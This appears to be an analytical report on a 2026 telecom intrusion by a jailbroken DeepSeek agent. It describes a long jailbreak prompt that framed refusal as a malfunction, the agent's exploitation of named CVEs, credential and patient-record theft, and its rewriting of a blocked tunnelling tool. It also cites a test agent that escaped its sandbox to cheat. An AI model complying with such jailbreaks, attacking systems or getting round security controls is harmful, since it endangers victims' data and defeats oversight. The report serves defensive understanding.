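# Operation Snowball: the two-week intrusion at a European telecom by a jailbroken DeepSeek agent

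## What happened and how it came to light

Operation Snowball is the name Malbear Labs, a malware-research group, gave to a 2026 intrusion in which an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations hosted on its data-centre and cloud infrastructure. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese language model that the attacker had jailbroken to carry out hacking tasks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's detailed summary of Malbear's findings, the agent broke into the provider, collected dozens of sets of login credentials, and reported reaching subscriber billing records and millions of patient records. Malbear published its findings on 8 November 2026 without naming the provider. Nearly all of the findings come from files the attacker had left on an unprotected server.

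The Hacker News' *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches* (2026) reports Malbear's account that the agent catalogued hundreds of assets on the network and copied out thousands of rows of billing and device records from the provider's internal billing platform. The agent also targeted 13 organisations, but Infosecurity Magazine points out that Malbear's post does not say whether the agent breached all of them. *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*, from the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV, omits that distinction and reports that the agent compromised the telecom and 13 "affiliated" firms. The 13 had systems hosted on the provider's infrastructure, which is a looser tie than affiliation but enough to put them within reach of an intruder inside it.

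### Agents, jailbreaks and open weights

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn one into an agent, somebody has to connect it to tools such as a command line, the text interface administrators use to control computers. The software that connects them is called the agent framework. The operator (the person who sets up the agent) states a goal, and the framework passes it to the model. The model writes a command, the framework runs it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. This loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the operator stops it.

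A model retains nothing from one run to the next unless something feeds the information back in, so agent frameworks save notes and reports to disk for later runs to use. Many also keep a full transcript of each run, including the operator's messages, the model's text, and the commands and their results. Unlike an intruder working by hand, one who uses an agent may therefore leave a running commentary without giving it much thought.

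Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, including requests to break into other people's computers. A jailbreak is input written to get around these refusals. In Snowball, the jailbreak was a prompt of about 78,000 characters, and Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's refusals by retraining it. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what it writes, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or alter the model. The developer cannot see retraining on a private machine or recall the copy. Infosecurity Magazine and Știrile ProTV describe only a prompt in the Snowball case, so the model was probably the same one everyone else uses, which would mean that tests of DeepSeek's ordinary models have some bearing on what happened.

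### DeepSeek Flash

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company best known for capable open-weight models that cost little to run. In AI model names, "Flash" usually means a smaller, faster member of a model family. It is not unusual for an intruder to use DeepSeek's models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, told The Business Times (*Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*) that Chinese hackers favour them because they perform well, cost little to run, are easy to customise and have lax safeguards against hacking. The firm had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, a more powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and thought it too expensive for hackers to run.

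It is unclear which release of Flash the operator used. Infosecurity Magazine and The Hacker News both give the name without a version number. NewsBreak's *Top 10 Cybersecurity Stories This Week* (2026) gives the model's context length, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, as one million tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. NewsBreak is an aggregator, which makes its digest a weak source for a technical specification. If the figure is right, the jailbreak prompt took up less than a tenth of the context, leaving the rest for commands, their output and the agent's notes.

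The accounts also don't establish where the model ran. The operator could have downloaded the weights and run them on private hardware, or could have paid DeepSeek or another company to run the model and sent it requests over the internet. A company that served the requests could have closed the account, and it might still have records that could confirm or correct the transcripts. If the operator ran a private copy, no company would have had such records or an account to close.

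Știrile ProTV comes closest to reporting where the model ran. It says that Malbear's founder found, on the attacker's server, a version of DeepSeek Flash with its safety restrictions removed. This wording is more likely a journalist's shorthand for the attacker's whole setup than a finding that the model itself was on the server, because the same article attributes the removal of the restrictions to a prompt, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions only transcripts and reports among the contents of the folder.

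### Malbear Labs and the open directory

Știrile ProTV, relaying an interview in the British newspaper Metro, calls Malbear Labs a non-profit that identifies and analyses malware, while *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026), in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, calls it a security firm. Malbear's founder is Anna Pham. *Anna Pham*, a staff profile from The DFIR Report, a group that studies intrusions, describes a threat researcher who specialises in taking malware apart. The profile does not mention Malbear, so she may or may not be the same person.

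Malbear's earlier work is better evidence of its competence. Malbear Labs' *Novel Malware Built to Survive the Analyst*, a long technical post of 22 September 2026, analyzes four malicious programs recovered from a different intrusion. Malbear reverse-engineered the programs while a second team, Threat Hunting Labs, traced the intrusion and the attacker's actions, so each team had evidence the other lacked. The press accounts of Snowball mention no such partner.

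Pham told Metro, as Știrile ProTV reports, that a suspicious server turned up during a routine check of an online database of cyber threats. The attacker's working directory was open, so anyone who found the address could list and download its files without a password. It held the agent's own reports and more than 70 session transcripts, an average of about five a day over the two weeks. Intruders often set up a bare web server to move tools and stolen files between machines, and security researchers look for ones that have been carelessly left open.

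The operator and the agent wrote to each other in Chinese. Malbear judged the activity consistent with an operator of Chinese origin but did not link it to any state. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI Agent自主入侵歐洲電信商 美國資安局令聯邦機構速修思科漏洞* (2026) refers to a Chinese hacking group, which is more than Malbear claimed. Files in Chinese are evidence of the writer's language, but little evidence of the writer's employer or location.

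### Timeline

The agent got into the provider through a flaw in Cisco BroadWorks, software that telecom companies use to run telephone services. Its public identifier is CVE-2026-20320. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, later added the flaw to its KEV catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The public CVE and KEV records provide the firmest dates in this account.

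| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | Cisco releases a fix for the BroadWorks flaw | 商傳媒 |
| Dates unpublished | The agent attacks the provider and the hosted organisations for more than two weeks | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Early November | Pham finds the open directory | Știrile ProTV |
| 8 November | Malbear publishes its findings | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 10 November | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | The Hacker News |
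| 11–13 November | Trade and general press cover the case | The Hacker News, Amar Ujala |
| 24 November | Deadline for US federal agencies to install the fix | The Hacker News |

商傳媒 dates the August fix to the previous year, which must be a mistake, since The Hacker News dates it to August 2026. The early-November date for the discovery is based on the phrase "this month" in an undated article, whose writer may have conflated the discovery with its publication. If the date is right, Pham had about a week to read more than 70 transcripts and write them up.

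The missing dates of the intrusion are a more serious gap, because they determine how negligent the provider looks. The attack lasted over two weeks and Malbear had records of it by 8 November, so it must have begun by about 25 October. Amar Ujala reports that a fix already existed when the attacker got in, and NewsBreak reports that the provider had not installed it. If both are right, the intrusion began between 19 August, when the fix became available, and late October, and the provider had left a known hole open for anywhere from a few days to nine weeks. None of the accounts suggests an earlier start, which would mean the agent used a flaw that had no fix yet and would make the provider look less negligent.

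CISA's listing came two days after Malbear's post. Its deadline binds US federal agencies, not European companies. The agency cited evidence of active exploitation, and 商傳媒 presents the order as a response to the attack on the telecom. That may well be right, but if CISA acted on Malbear's post, the listing is not independent evidence of the attack.

Early coverage focused on either the software flaws or the AI agent. Arghire (2026), in *Threat Actors Exploit Openwave, Cisco BroadWorks Vulnerabilities* for the trade publication SecurityWeek, focused on the flaws, pairing the Cisco one with another that CISA had listed on the same day. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Jailbroken DeepSeek Agent Evades Antivirus in Telecom Attack*, published on the same date as Arghire's article, put the agent in the headline but used "reportedly" when describing the breach and the patient data. When Amar Ujala ran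 its explainer on 13 November, the provider was still unnamed and no third party had checked the scale of the patient data.

Infosecurity Magazine, Știrile ProTV and 商傳媒 quote no victim or European regulator. Știrile ProTV reports that DeepSeek was asked for comment, but its article includes no reply. DeepSeek had also not responded to questions from The Business Times about hackers' use of its models in general.

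### The kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence comes from the attacker's own files, and its quality varies even within a single transcript. When the agent ran a command on one of the provider's machines, the output came from that machine. But the model itself wrote the agent's reports about its work, and language models sometimes claim more than they have achieved. A transcript may contain both, so it matters a great deal which one supports a given claim.

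Outside those files, the public record consists only of Cisco's notice of the flaw and CISA's listing of it. These establish that the flaw is real and that somebody has exploited it, but not what happened inside one telecom's network. Researchers have also recovered files from other intrusions that used AI agents, which help in judging how unusual Snowball is. Snowball can also be compared with controlled tests of how readily DeepSeek's models refuse hacking requests and how far agents get on practice networks where the right answer is known in advance. The most useful evidence would be the provider's logs, which could show what the agent reached and how much data left the network. Malbear does not say in its post whether it checked its findings with any victim.

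## How the agent was set up and how much the human did

The transcripts include the operator's messages, so Malbear could distinguish much of what the operator did from what the agent did. Investigators often have less evidence. Earlier in 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another attacker's DeepSeek agent. The team could recover only the operator's initial task from one of the agent's attack sessions, so it is unclear whether the operator intervened later.

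### The framework and its toolkit

Infosecurity Magazine describes the Snowball framework as custom, so someone apparently built or adapted it for the purpose. DeepSeek Flash chose each command. The setup also included a very long prompt, a toolkit for exploiting software flaws, and a folder where transcripts and reports accumulated. The press accounts do not describe the code that connected these parts.

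According to The Hacker News, the agent could exploit 18 known flaws in 13 products, besides the one in Cisco BroadWorks. The flaws have CVE numbers from 2013 to 2026, and the products range from web portals to firewalls. Infosecurity Magazine more cautiously credits the agent with exploiting two of these flaws. It reports that Malbear listed more than a dozen others that the agent had targeted, found or kept in its toolkit, with none marked as exploited. Stored attack code may not work, and noticing a flaw does not mean the agent could exploit it, so the list of 18 is better evidence of what the agent looked for than of what it could do.

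It is unclear whether the operator or the agent assembled the toolkit used in Snowball. A language model learns about software flaws from its training data, which ends some time before the model's release, and Cisco disclosed the BroadWorks flaw only in August 2026. Unless the operator was using a very new release of Flash, either the operator supplied the details or the agent looked them up. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that another agent, studied by Unit 42, downloaded public attack code from the internet itself and tried it on targets it had found.

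### How work carried over between sessions

None of the published accounts explains how one session picked up where the last had stopped, but two details suggest that some information carried over. The operator followed up on a list of flaws that the agent had compiled, and the agent kept a score that had reached 3,725 points by the time Pham found it. If the list and the score outlasted a single session, they must have been stored in files.

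The simplest arrangement would be for the framework to load the latest report at the start of each session. The operator may instead have pasted in the relevant notes by hand, which would have meant starting and briefing more than 70 sessions in a little over two weeks. That would be a fair amount of human work for an intrusion supposedly handed over to an agent. Either way, mistakes would carry over. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had broken into a machine, it would start the next session with that false belief.

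### The jailbreak prompt

The accounts do not give the prompt's language. Its 78,000 characters would be roughly 13,000 words in English, but many more in Chinese, where one or two characters usually make a word.

Știrile ProTV reports that the jailbreak used a method people share openly on code-hosting sites, so the operator did not write all of it from scratch. NewsBreak lists that public template and the 78,000-character prompt separately, but Știrile ProTV and Infosecurity Magazine describe a single prompt, so it is unclear how much of the text the operator wrote. Știrile ProTV also reports that after jailbreaking the model, the operator gave it 400 lines of malicious instructions for tasks such as stealing passwords and finding security flaws. These could be a separate document or the same prompt measured in lines, since 78,000 characters over 400 lines is 195 characters a line, about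 the length of a long sentence.

NewsBreak calls the jailbreak text a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the framework sends to the model ahead of the conversation each time it requests the next step. When a session grows too long for the model's context, a framework usually trims old messages and keeps the system prompt. If NewsBreak is right, the jailbreak was in the model's context for every command it wrote, however long the session ran.

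Pham singled out the prompt's instruction to treat refusing a request as a malfunction. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but also to follow instructions and correct their errors. If a model is told that refusal is an error, the training to follow instructions and correct errors could plausibly override the training to refuse. Nobody has published a test of whether this happened here.

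### Why the absence of refusals is hard to interpret

Malbear found no refusals in more than 70 transcripts. If the sessions had been independent, zero refusals in 70 would put the true refusal rate below about 4%, with 95% confidence. They were not independent, since they shared a prompt and probably their notes, but the record is still good evidence that the model, prompt and framework together reliably produced a compliant agent.

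It is much weaker evidence about which parts of the prompt mattered. As far as anyone has reported, the operator never ran the same tasks with parts of the prompt missing. The prompt may have worked entirely because of the instruction about malfunctions, the game with points, the borrowed template, or its length. It is also possible that most of the 78,000 characters did nothing and that the operator kept them because the agent was working.

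The transcripts also don't show that DeepSeek Flash would have refused without a jailbreak. In the Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, says that Western models' safeguards take much more effort to get around than DeepSeek's. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, examined files that a range of attackers had left behind and found that most of them had talked their models into complying without any sophisticated technique. On that evidence, the operator may have needed far less than a 78,000-character jailbreak. An operator who built one that long had perhaps run into refusals earlier, but copying a popular template takes little effort, and an attacker might do it as a precaution.

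The way the operator gave orders also matters, because a model is most likely to refuse when a person asks outright for something harmful. Many of the operator's messages were as short as "Go on", which contains nothing to object to. The harmful request was in the standing instructions, and after that the model mostly saw commands and their output, much of which would look like ordinary network administration. Some of it would look suspicious, and a cautious model had plenty of chances to stop. But a series of mostly small technical steps tests a model's refusals differently than a direct request to break into a telecom does.

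There could also be a selection effect. If the operator developed the prompt by trial and error, they would have discarded the versions that failed, perhaps along with their transcripts, and only the successful version would have reached the folder Pham found. Running the same tasks on the same model with and without the prompt would largely show how much difference the prompt made. Without such a comparison, controlled tests of how often DeepSeek's models refuse hacking requests are better evidence of how the model behaves without the prompt than anything in the Snowball files.

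### The scoring scheme

According to Știrile ProTV, the agent treated the campaign as a video game and gave itself points for each break-in. It got up to 50 points for a server and 2,000 for "the security platform", which the article does not identify.

The score was only text that the model read and wrote, so the points did not train it. In reinforcement learning, a developer adjusts the model's parameters so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common, while here the parameters stayed the same. But text can still steer a model. The security platform was worth as many points as 40 servers at the top rate, so an agent following the rules had a reason to go after it. The game may also have been part of the jailbreak, since it presents a break-in as a move in a game. The score gave an operator who checked in only occasionally a single number to look at.

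It is tempting to turn 3,725 points into a number of breaches, but the arithmetic does not allow it. Suppose the two awards that Știrile ProTV describes were the only ones. Two awards for the security platform would already make 4,000, so the agent can have claimed at most one, and servers must account for the rest. That still leaves many possibilities:

| Security platform | Servers | Points | Number of servers |
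|---|---|---|---|
| 1 award of 2,000 | 34 at 50 points and 1 at 25 | 2,000 + 1,700 + 25 = 3,725 | 35 |
| 1 award of 2,000 | 69 at 25 points | 2,000 + 1,725 = 3,725 | 69 |
| None | 74 at 50 points and 1 at 25 | 3,700 + 25 = 3,725 | 75 |
| None | 149 at 25 points | 149 × 25 = 3,725 | 149 |

At 5 points a server, the same total would mean 745 servers. The scheme may well have included awards that the article leaves out, such as points for stolen passwords or databases. The agent could then have earned much of its total without entering another server, so the number of servers could be below 35.

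The agent also kept its own score. It could have counted one server twice in different sessions, or claimed points for access it only believed it had. It chose the size of each award too, because each was worth "up to 50" points. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the operator or Malbear checked the total of 3,725 against the commands and their output, and until somebody does, the total is no more reliable than the agent's other reports about itself.

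### What the operator did

Much of the human work came before the first attack, when somebody set up the framework, adapted the jailbreak and wrote the instructions. Amar Ujala makes this point to counter the idea that the intrusion was entirely the machine's doing. A person decided to build the framework, but it is unclear how much of its code the operator wrote unaided, since programmers now routinely have AI write code for them.

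The operator wrote little during the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in some messages the operator set a target subnet (a block of neighbouring addresses on a network), put three internal hosts off-limits and followed up on the agent's list of flaws. Other messages were just "Go on" or "Stop". According to Știrile ProTV, Pham told Metro that the operator mainly checked the agent's progress and set the next objective.

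The brevity of these messages makes the operator's part look smaller than it was. "Go on" was enough of an instruction only because the agent already had pages of text about what to do. The three off-limits hosts are stronger evidence of the operator's involvement, because the operator had to know that these machines existed and have some reason to leave them alone. The published accounts don't give the reason, but perhaps the hosts were closely monitored, or so fragile that a crash would have alerted the provider. This tactical decision about individual machines doesn't quite fit Malbear's summary, as relayed by Infosecurity Magazine, of a person who handed the job to an AI and checked in from time to time. The operator was delegating, but also seems to have read the reports with some care.

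### What the agent decided alone

Within those limits, the agent scanned the network, looked for weak points, wrote the commands and interpreted the results. Its reaction to setbacks is the best evidence that it made its own decisions. When endpoint security blocked one of its attacks, it changed its approach without direction from the operator, and it wrote a replacement for a tool that had also been blocked. A transcript is good evidence on this point because it should include any message the operator sent between the failure and the new attempt.

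Other decisions are harder to attribute to either the agent or the operator. The agent compiled the list of flaws, but the operator followed up on it and may have chosen which ones to pursue. The agent also collected passwords, but its instructions covered stealing them. Someone who saw only the commands would think the agent had taken more initiative than it did.

The agent may even have made the mistake that exposed the operation. The accounts of Snowball do not identify who or what left the directory open, but in the case that Unit 42 studied, the attacker's agent exposed the whole operation by misconfiguring a file server, according to Help Net Security.

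### How autonomous the agent was

Snowball's operator set the target and objectives and could halt the campaign. The agent did much of the planning and nearly all of the execution, and it recovered from failures unaided. People use "autonomous" to mean the ability to do any of these things, so the word fairly describes how the agent worked between the operator's messages but is misleading for the campaign as a whole.

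How misleading this is depends on why the operator sent "Go on". The agent may have finished a piece of work, reported back and waited for a reply. If so, the intrusion advanced in bursts, and its pace depended on how often a person checked in. Alternatively, the agent might have continued without the message. Three figures would largely settle this: the number of messages the operator sent, the number of commands the agent ran between them, and the longest stretch it worked unattended. All three should be recoverable from the transcripts, but the press accounts don't give them.

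The same difficulty arose with JADEPUFFER, an earlier extortion attack that the security company Sysdig analysed. Despite its headline, Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) cites TechCrunch's reporting that a human took part in the initial set-up. Snowball had human supervision as well as human set-up, so it has a weaker claim to be called "fully autonomous". By November 2026 some attackers had gone further in at least one respect. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's threat-intelligence group and its security subsidiary Mandiant found at least one operation that no longer needed a human to turn a newly released patch into a working attack.

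The agent in Unit 42's case had more control over its choice of targets than Snowball's. It found 84 exposed servers running one product, judged that only one of them might be vulnerable, failed to break into it, and then picked a different product with far more exposed installations. None of its autonomous attacks succeeded, while the same attacker's manual attacks succeeded three times. A person chose the target for Snowball's agent, which apparently got much further, but the two operations differed in too many other ways to attribute this to the human guidance.

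Pham believes the agent, working without breaks, achieved more in two weeks than the operator could have done without a team, Știrile ProTV reports. The claim about speed is plausible, but it doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because the operator's skill is unknown. Cisco Talos found that an attacker's existing skill has a large effect on what they can accomplish with AI. Novices got limited results, while advanced users built far more capable tools. Whoever set up Snowball was competent enough to build a working framework, so some of the operation's success may be due to that person.

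### Whether the agent was rogue

Pham also rejected the idea that this was a rogue AI. She said the agent did what the operator had set it up to do, and did it very efficiently. In other incidents, by contrast, an AI system attacked a target that no person had chosen. McKerchar's *When the "attacker" is an AI agent* describes one from 2026, in which an OpenAI test agent broke out of its research environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on a test.

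Pham's judgement fits everything in the accounts about the operator's orders, but they omit whether the agent avoided the three off-limits hosts, which would be the most direct check. Știrile ProTV defines a rogue AI as one that acts against its creators. By that definition, whether the agent was rogue depends on who counts as its creator. The agent obeyed the person who assembled it, but if DeepSeek trained the model to refuse this kind of work, the agent acted against the wishes of the company that made the model.

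The framework was not built specifically for attacking telecoms, and Pham warned that it could be used against anything the agent could reach, so a person chose this provider as the target. It is less certain that a person also chose the organisations hosted there. The published accounts do not establish whether the operator directed the agent to the healthcare organisation's patient records or the agent found them while working through the network and reported them along with its other finds.

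## How the intrusion moved from a telephone platform to hospital data

The agent took several steps to get from its entry point to the patient records. According to Malbear, it first read files on the provider's telephone platform. It also took over two servers running much older software, collected passwords and reached internal databases. The press accounts cover the flaws it used, but not when each step happened or how it led to the next.

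### The telephone platform

BroadWorks handles calls, voicemail and conferencing for a telecom's business customers. The agent attacked its Xtended Services Platform, which runs the websites and software interfaces that people use to manage phone accounts. Customers need to connect to it from outside, so telecoms usually put it at the edge of their networks. The Hacker News quotes Malbear as calling this platform the primary target on the provider's infrastructure.

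The flaw, CVE-2026-20320, is in how BroadWorks reads XML, a text format that programs use to exchange data. An XML message can refer to outside content, such as a file, and the program reading the message may fetch that content and insert it. This is dangerous when a stranger writes the message, because the stranger then chooses the file. According to Cisco's security advisory (2026), BroadWorks followed such references by default in a service that other programs use to set up phone accounts. An attacker did not need to log in.

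The advisory's title describes the flaw as "blind" and "out-of-band", meaning that the server doesn't return the file in its reply, so the attacker has to make it send the contents to another machine. This is harder to do and can leave a noticeable trace, because a telephone platform has little reason to connect to an unfamiliar address. If the provider kept records of outgoing connections, it might be able to tell from them when the agent got in.

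Cisco rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20320* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public register, gives the ratings behind that score. Ease of attack contributes about 3.9 points, the maximum, because an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network without a password, special conditions or a user's help. Harm contributes about 3.6 of a possible 5.9 points, because the flaw exposes files but does not let an attacker change data or shut down the service. An equally easy attack that could expose files, change data and shut down the service would score 9.8.

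According to Cisco, the flaw affected four BroadWorks products in any configuration, and the only remedy was to upgrade to release RI.2026.07. The provider was running Release 23, which follows a different numbering scheme, so the platform may have been years out of date.

### Why reading files can be enough

The flaw's severity score does not account for what a particular company keeps in its files. Business systems log in to one another automatically, so administrators often store passwords and keys in files on the servers. An intruder who reads those files can log in to other systems with valid credentials, and those logins are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones.

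The Hacker News quotes Malbear as saying that the agent recovered the "system identity private key" and SSL material from the telephone platform. A private key is a secret file that a computer uses to prove its identity. Someone with a copy may be able to impersonate the computer or log in to other machines that trust it. SSL is the older name for the encryption that protects web connections, and a stolen SSL key could help an intruder set up a convincing copy of the provider's customer portal. None of the accounts reports that the agent used these keys.

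The flaw gave access only to files that the BroadWorks user account could read, so files reserved for a full administrator should have been out of reach. It also gave no way to run commands on the platform, so the agent could take files from it but could not operate from it unless it logged in with stolen credentials.

### Two old flaws and the internal networks

The agent gained much more from CVE-2020-7961, a 2020 flaw in Liferay, which is software for building company websites and staff portals. The flaw lets an outsider run code on a Liferay server by sending it data. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent used it to get root access (full control of a Linux machine) on a host connected to several internal networks.

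The host's network connections were probably as valuable as control of the host itself. Companies divide their networks so that someone who takes over a web server cannot go straight to the billing database. A machine connected to several networks weakens those divisions, because an intruder who controls it can tunnel through it, sending traffic to networks closed to the outside.

The agent gained a second foothold through CVE-2013-2165, a flaw in RichFaces, a set of components for building web pages. RichFaces was running on JBoss, a server program for Java applications. Like the Liferay flaw, CVE-2013-2165 lets an attacker run code on the server. A second foothold gives an intruder another place to work from and a way back in if an administrator restarts or cleans up the first machine.

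The newest flaw gave the agent the least access because it only exposed files. The agent gained control of machines through older flaws that had been public for about six and 13 years.

It is unclear how the agent got from the telephone platform to the Liferay host. It may have logged in to an internal machine with a stolen key or password and found Liferay from there. Or the Liferay server may have been open to the internet all along, since Liferay often runs public websites. The JBoss server may have been open to the internet too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Malbear advised companies to treat any internet-exposed copy of JBoss Application Server 6, which no longer receives updates, as already compromised. Malbear may have given this advice because the agent attacked such a server from outside.

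If so, the steps of the intrusion depended on each other less than the press accounts suggest. The agent could have come in by two or three separate routes, and fixing BroadWorks alone would not have kept it out. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the agent entered through BroadWorks and "went on to" exploit the other two flaws, which gives the order of events but does not establish that one step made the next possible.

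### Passwords and a healthcare directory

Once the agent controlled machines inside the network, it could take some steps without exploiting a software flaw. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the transcripts showed it extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's Active Directory data.

The agent had catalogued hundreds of assets on the network where it could try credentials. Trying, say, 36 sets of credentials on 300 machines would take 10,800 logins. Ordinary hacking tools can do that without AI, but so many failed logins are easy to notice. A language model can instead read the file where it found a password, work out which system the password probably belongs to, and try it there first. It isn't clear from the accounts which method this agent used.

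Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts and computers and controlling who can log in to what. The healthcare organisation's Active Directory data is some of the best evidence that the agent got beyond the provider's own systems and reached a customer's information. The agent may have obtained it without breaking into the healthcare organisation's network, because the provider hosted systems for its customers and the data could have come from a backup or a management server.

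"Active Directory data" is also ambiguous. It could mean, for example, a list of staff usernames, which would help an intruder guess passwords and find administrators. A full copy of the directory's database would be far more serious because it includes scrambled versions of everyone's passwords. An intruder can try to crack these or, in some cases, use them as they are. It is unclear from accounts of the intrusion which data the agent had.

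### Billing records and monitoring backups

The agent also reached the provider's internal billing platform, though the published accounts do not explain how. It may have used stolen credentials, since a server that works with billing data usually needs a stored password to access it. The Hacker News reports that the agent took thousands of rows. A telecom's billing system would normally hold far more, so this may have been only a sample.

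The agent's reports also listed about 80 backups from Zabbix, a program administrators use to monitor machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the backups covered the provider's managed-services customers, companies that pay it to run some of their IT.

Monitoring backups could be more useful to an intruder than patient records. A monitoring system needs a list of the machines on a network, their addresses and often the software they run. It may also store passwords for those machines. A backup can contain all of this, so an intruder could use it to learn the layout of a customer's network before attacking that customer.

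The 80 backups may cover fewer than 80 customers, because a company may keep many backups of the same system. It is unclear how many of the 13 hosted organisations were among those customers. The reports only listed the backups, so the agent may have opened them or only seen their names in a folder.

### The hospital database

The patient records were in an Oracle database belonging to TrakCare, a hospital information system. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the database still used default credentials, the username and password that come with a product and can be looked up by anyone. Amar Ujala says the millions of records were in tables of patients, vaccinations and appointments. One patient can have many appointments, so the number of people affected could be well below the number of records.

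Attacking the database took very little skill, because the agent needed only a network connection and a password that was effectively public, not a software flaw. Getting the connection was harder, because a hospital database should not be reachable from the internet. The agent most likely connected through the Liferay host, which was attached to several internal networks, but none of the accounts states that it did. It could also have used the JBoss server or a tunnel through another machine.

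The TrakCare data was in an Oracle database, which is slightly odd because TrakCare's maker, InterSystems, builds it on its own database software. The Oracle database could be a secondary copy that the hospital or its supplier kept for reporting or for passing data to other systems. That might explain why nobody had changed the password, since people tend to look after a copy less carefully than the main system. It might also mean that the database held only part of each patient's record. This is a guess from the product names, as the accounts don't describe the database's purpose.

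Intruders routinely try default passwords on databases they find, whatever the databases contain, so the use of one here doesn't establish whether the operator sent the agent after patient data.

### Whether the agent evaded antivirus

In the two incidents that Infosecurity Magazine describes, endpoint security detected what the agent was doing and stopped it. The headline of Laurente-Ticong's article nevertheless describes the agent as evading antivirus, which most readers would take to mean that it went undetected.

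In one incident, the agent tried to exploit PwnKit (CVE-2021-4034), a flaw in a standard Linux component that allows an ordinary user account to gain root access. Endpoint security blocked the attempt, and the agent changed its approach. It is unclear what it did instead, whether that gave it root access, or which machine it was on, though it may have been the Liferay host. A flaw in a web program usually gives an attacker only the rights of the account running that program, so either the provider was running Liferay as root or the agent needed a further step to take full control.

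In the other incident, the agent wrote its own tunnelling tool after an existing one was blocked. Human intruders have long done the same, and it often works because many antivirus programs compare each file with a list of known malicious ones. That list is likely to include popular tunnelling tools, but it can't include one that was just written. Better endpoint security also watches how programs behave, so it could still catch a new tool when the tool starts relaying traffic.

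Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agent wrote the replacement tool, but not that the tool worked. "Evades" would be a fair description if the tool ran undetected. The word fits PwnKit poorly either way, since the agent apparently abandoned the blocked attack and tried something else.

Still, both incidents are good evidence that the agent could adapt. A fixed script would have stopped at the block or repeated the same failed step, but the agent saw from the results that something had gone wrong and found another option. Neither response required exceptional skill, though. A tunnelling program can be quite short, and a model that can code can write one without much difficulty.

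More importantly, the agent did this without waiting for the operator. Security software often works by delaying intruders, which gives defenders time to respond. If the agent had needed help after each block, the intrusion might have stalled for hours until the operator next checked in. An agent that immediately tries something else removes much of that delay.

It is unclear from the accounts whether anyone at the provider saw the alerts. Endpoint security normally raises an alert when it blocks something, but staff may not have been watching, or may have assumed that a blocked attack needed no further attention. If the blocks came early, the length of the intrusion suggests that nobody responded effectively to a warning that came perhaps two weeks before the end. But the transcripts may stop because the provider responded quickly to blocks that came near the end.

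It would also help to know how many times security software blocked the agent. Recovering from two blocks out of two would be impressive, but two out of 50 would suggest that the defences mostly held and the agent got through by persistence. The transcripts should include the failed attempts, so Malbear could probably count them.

### Which flaws the agent exploited

Press lists often mix the flaws the agent exploited with those it only had on file. The table below lists the 18 flaws from The Hacker News and the Cisco flaw, and marks those that the agent exploited or tried to exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

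| Product | What it is for | Year in CVE number | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco BroadWorks | Telephone services | 2026 | Exploited it |
| Liferay | Websites and staff portals | 2020 | Exploited it |
| JBoss RichFaces | Web applications | 2013 | Exploited it |
| Linux (PwnKit) | Operating system | 2021 | Tried it, but endpoint security blocked the attempt |
| ForgeRock OpenAM | Login management | 2021 | No reported exploitation |
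| SAP NetWeaver | Business software | 2022 | No reported exploitation |
| Cisco Expressway | Voice and video gateway | 2023 | No reported exploitation |
| Citrix NetScaler | Remote access and traffic management | 2023 | No reported exploitation |
| Qlik Sense (2 flaws) | Data analysis | 2023 | No reported exploitation |
| Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS (2 flaws) | Firewalls and remote access | 2024 | No reported exploitation |
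| Adobe Experience Manager | Website management | 2025 | No reported exploitation |
| VMware Cloud Director (4 flaws) | Management of hosted customers' cloud systems | 2026 | No reported exploitation |
| Claris FileMaker Server | Databases | 2026 | No reported exploitation |
| F5 BIG-IP | Traffic management | 2026 | No reported exploitation |

The agent reportedly exploited three of these 19 flaws. Press accounts identify only PwnKit as a flaw it tried and failed to exploit.

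Four of the flaws on the list are in VMware Cloud Director, which hosting companies use to give each customer a separate share of the same computing equipment. A general-purpose hacking toolkit would not obviously include so many flaws in one product, so the agent may have found Cloud Director on the provider's network and collected flaws to try against it. Control of that system could have given the agent a route into many hosted organisations at once, a much bigger breach than the one Malbear described. None of the accounts reports that the agent gained control of it.

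None of the three exploited flaws is reported as new. Discovering an unknown flaw usually takes much more skill than using one that somebody else has described. Snowball is therefore evidence that an agent can find and use known flaws across a large network, but not that it can discover unknown ones.

The Cisco flaw probably needed the most work, because it had been public for only weeks and there may have been little attack code to copy. In MITRE's entry, CISA assesses that attackers could automate the attack, which suggests that it takes little judgement once somebody has worked out the method. Cisco's advisory also gave readers a good start by naming the vulnerable service and the cause of the flaw. If nobody had published a working attack by then, the agent or its operator must have developed one, which would be more notable than reusing code for the Liferay and JBoss flaws. The press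 accounts leave out where the attack code came from, but the transcripts may show it.

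## What is confirmed and what rests on the agent's own reports

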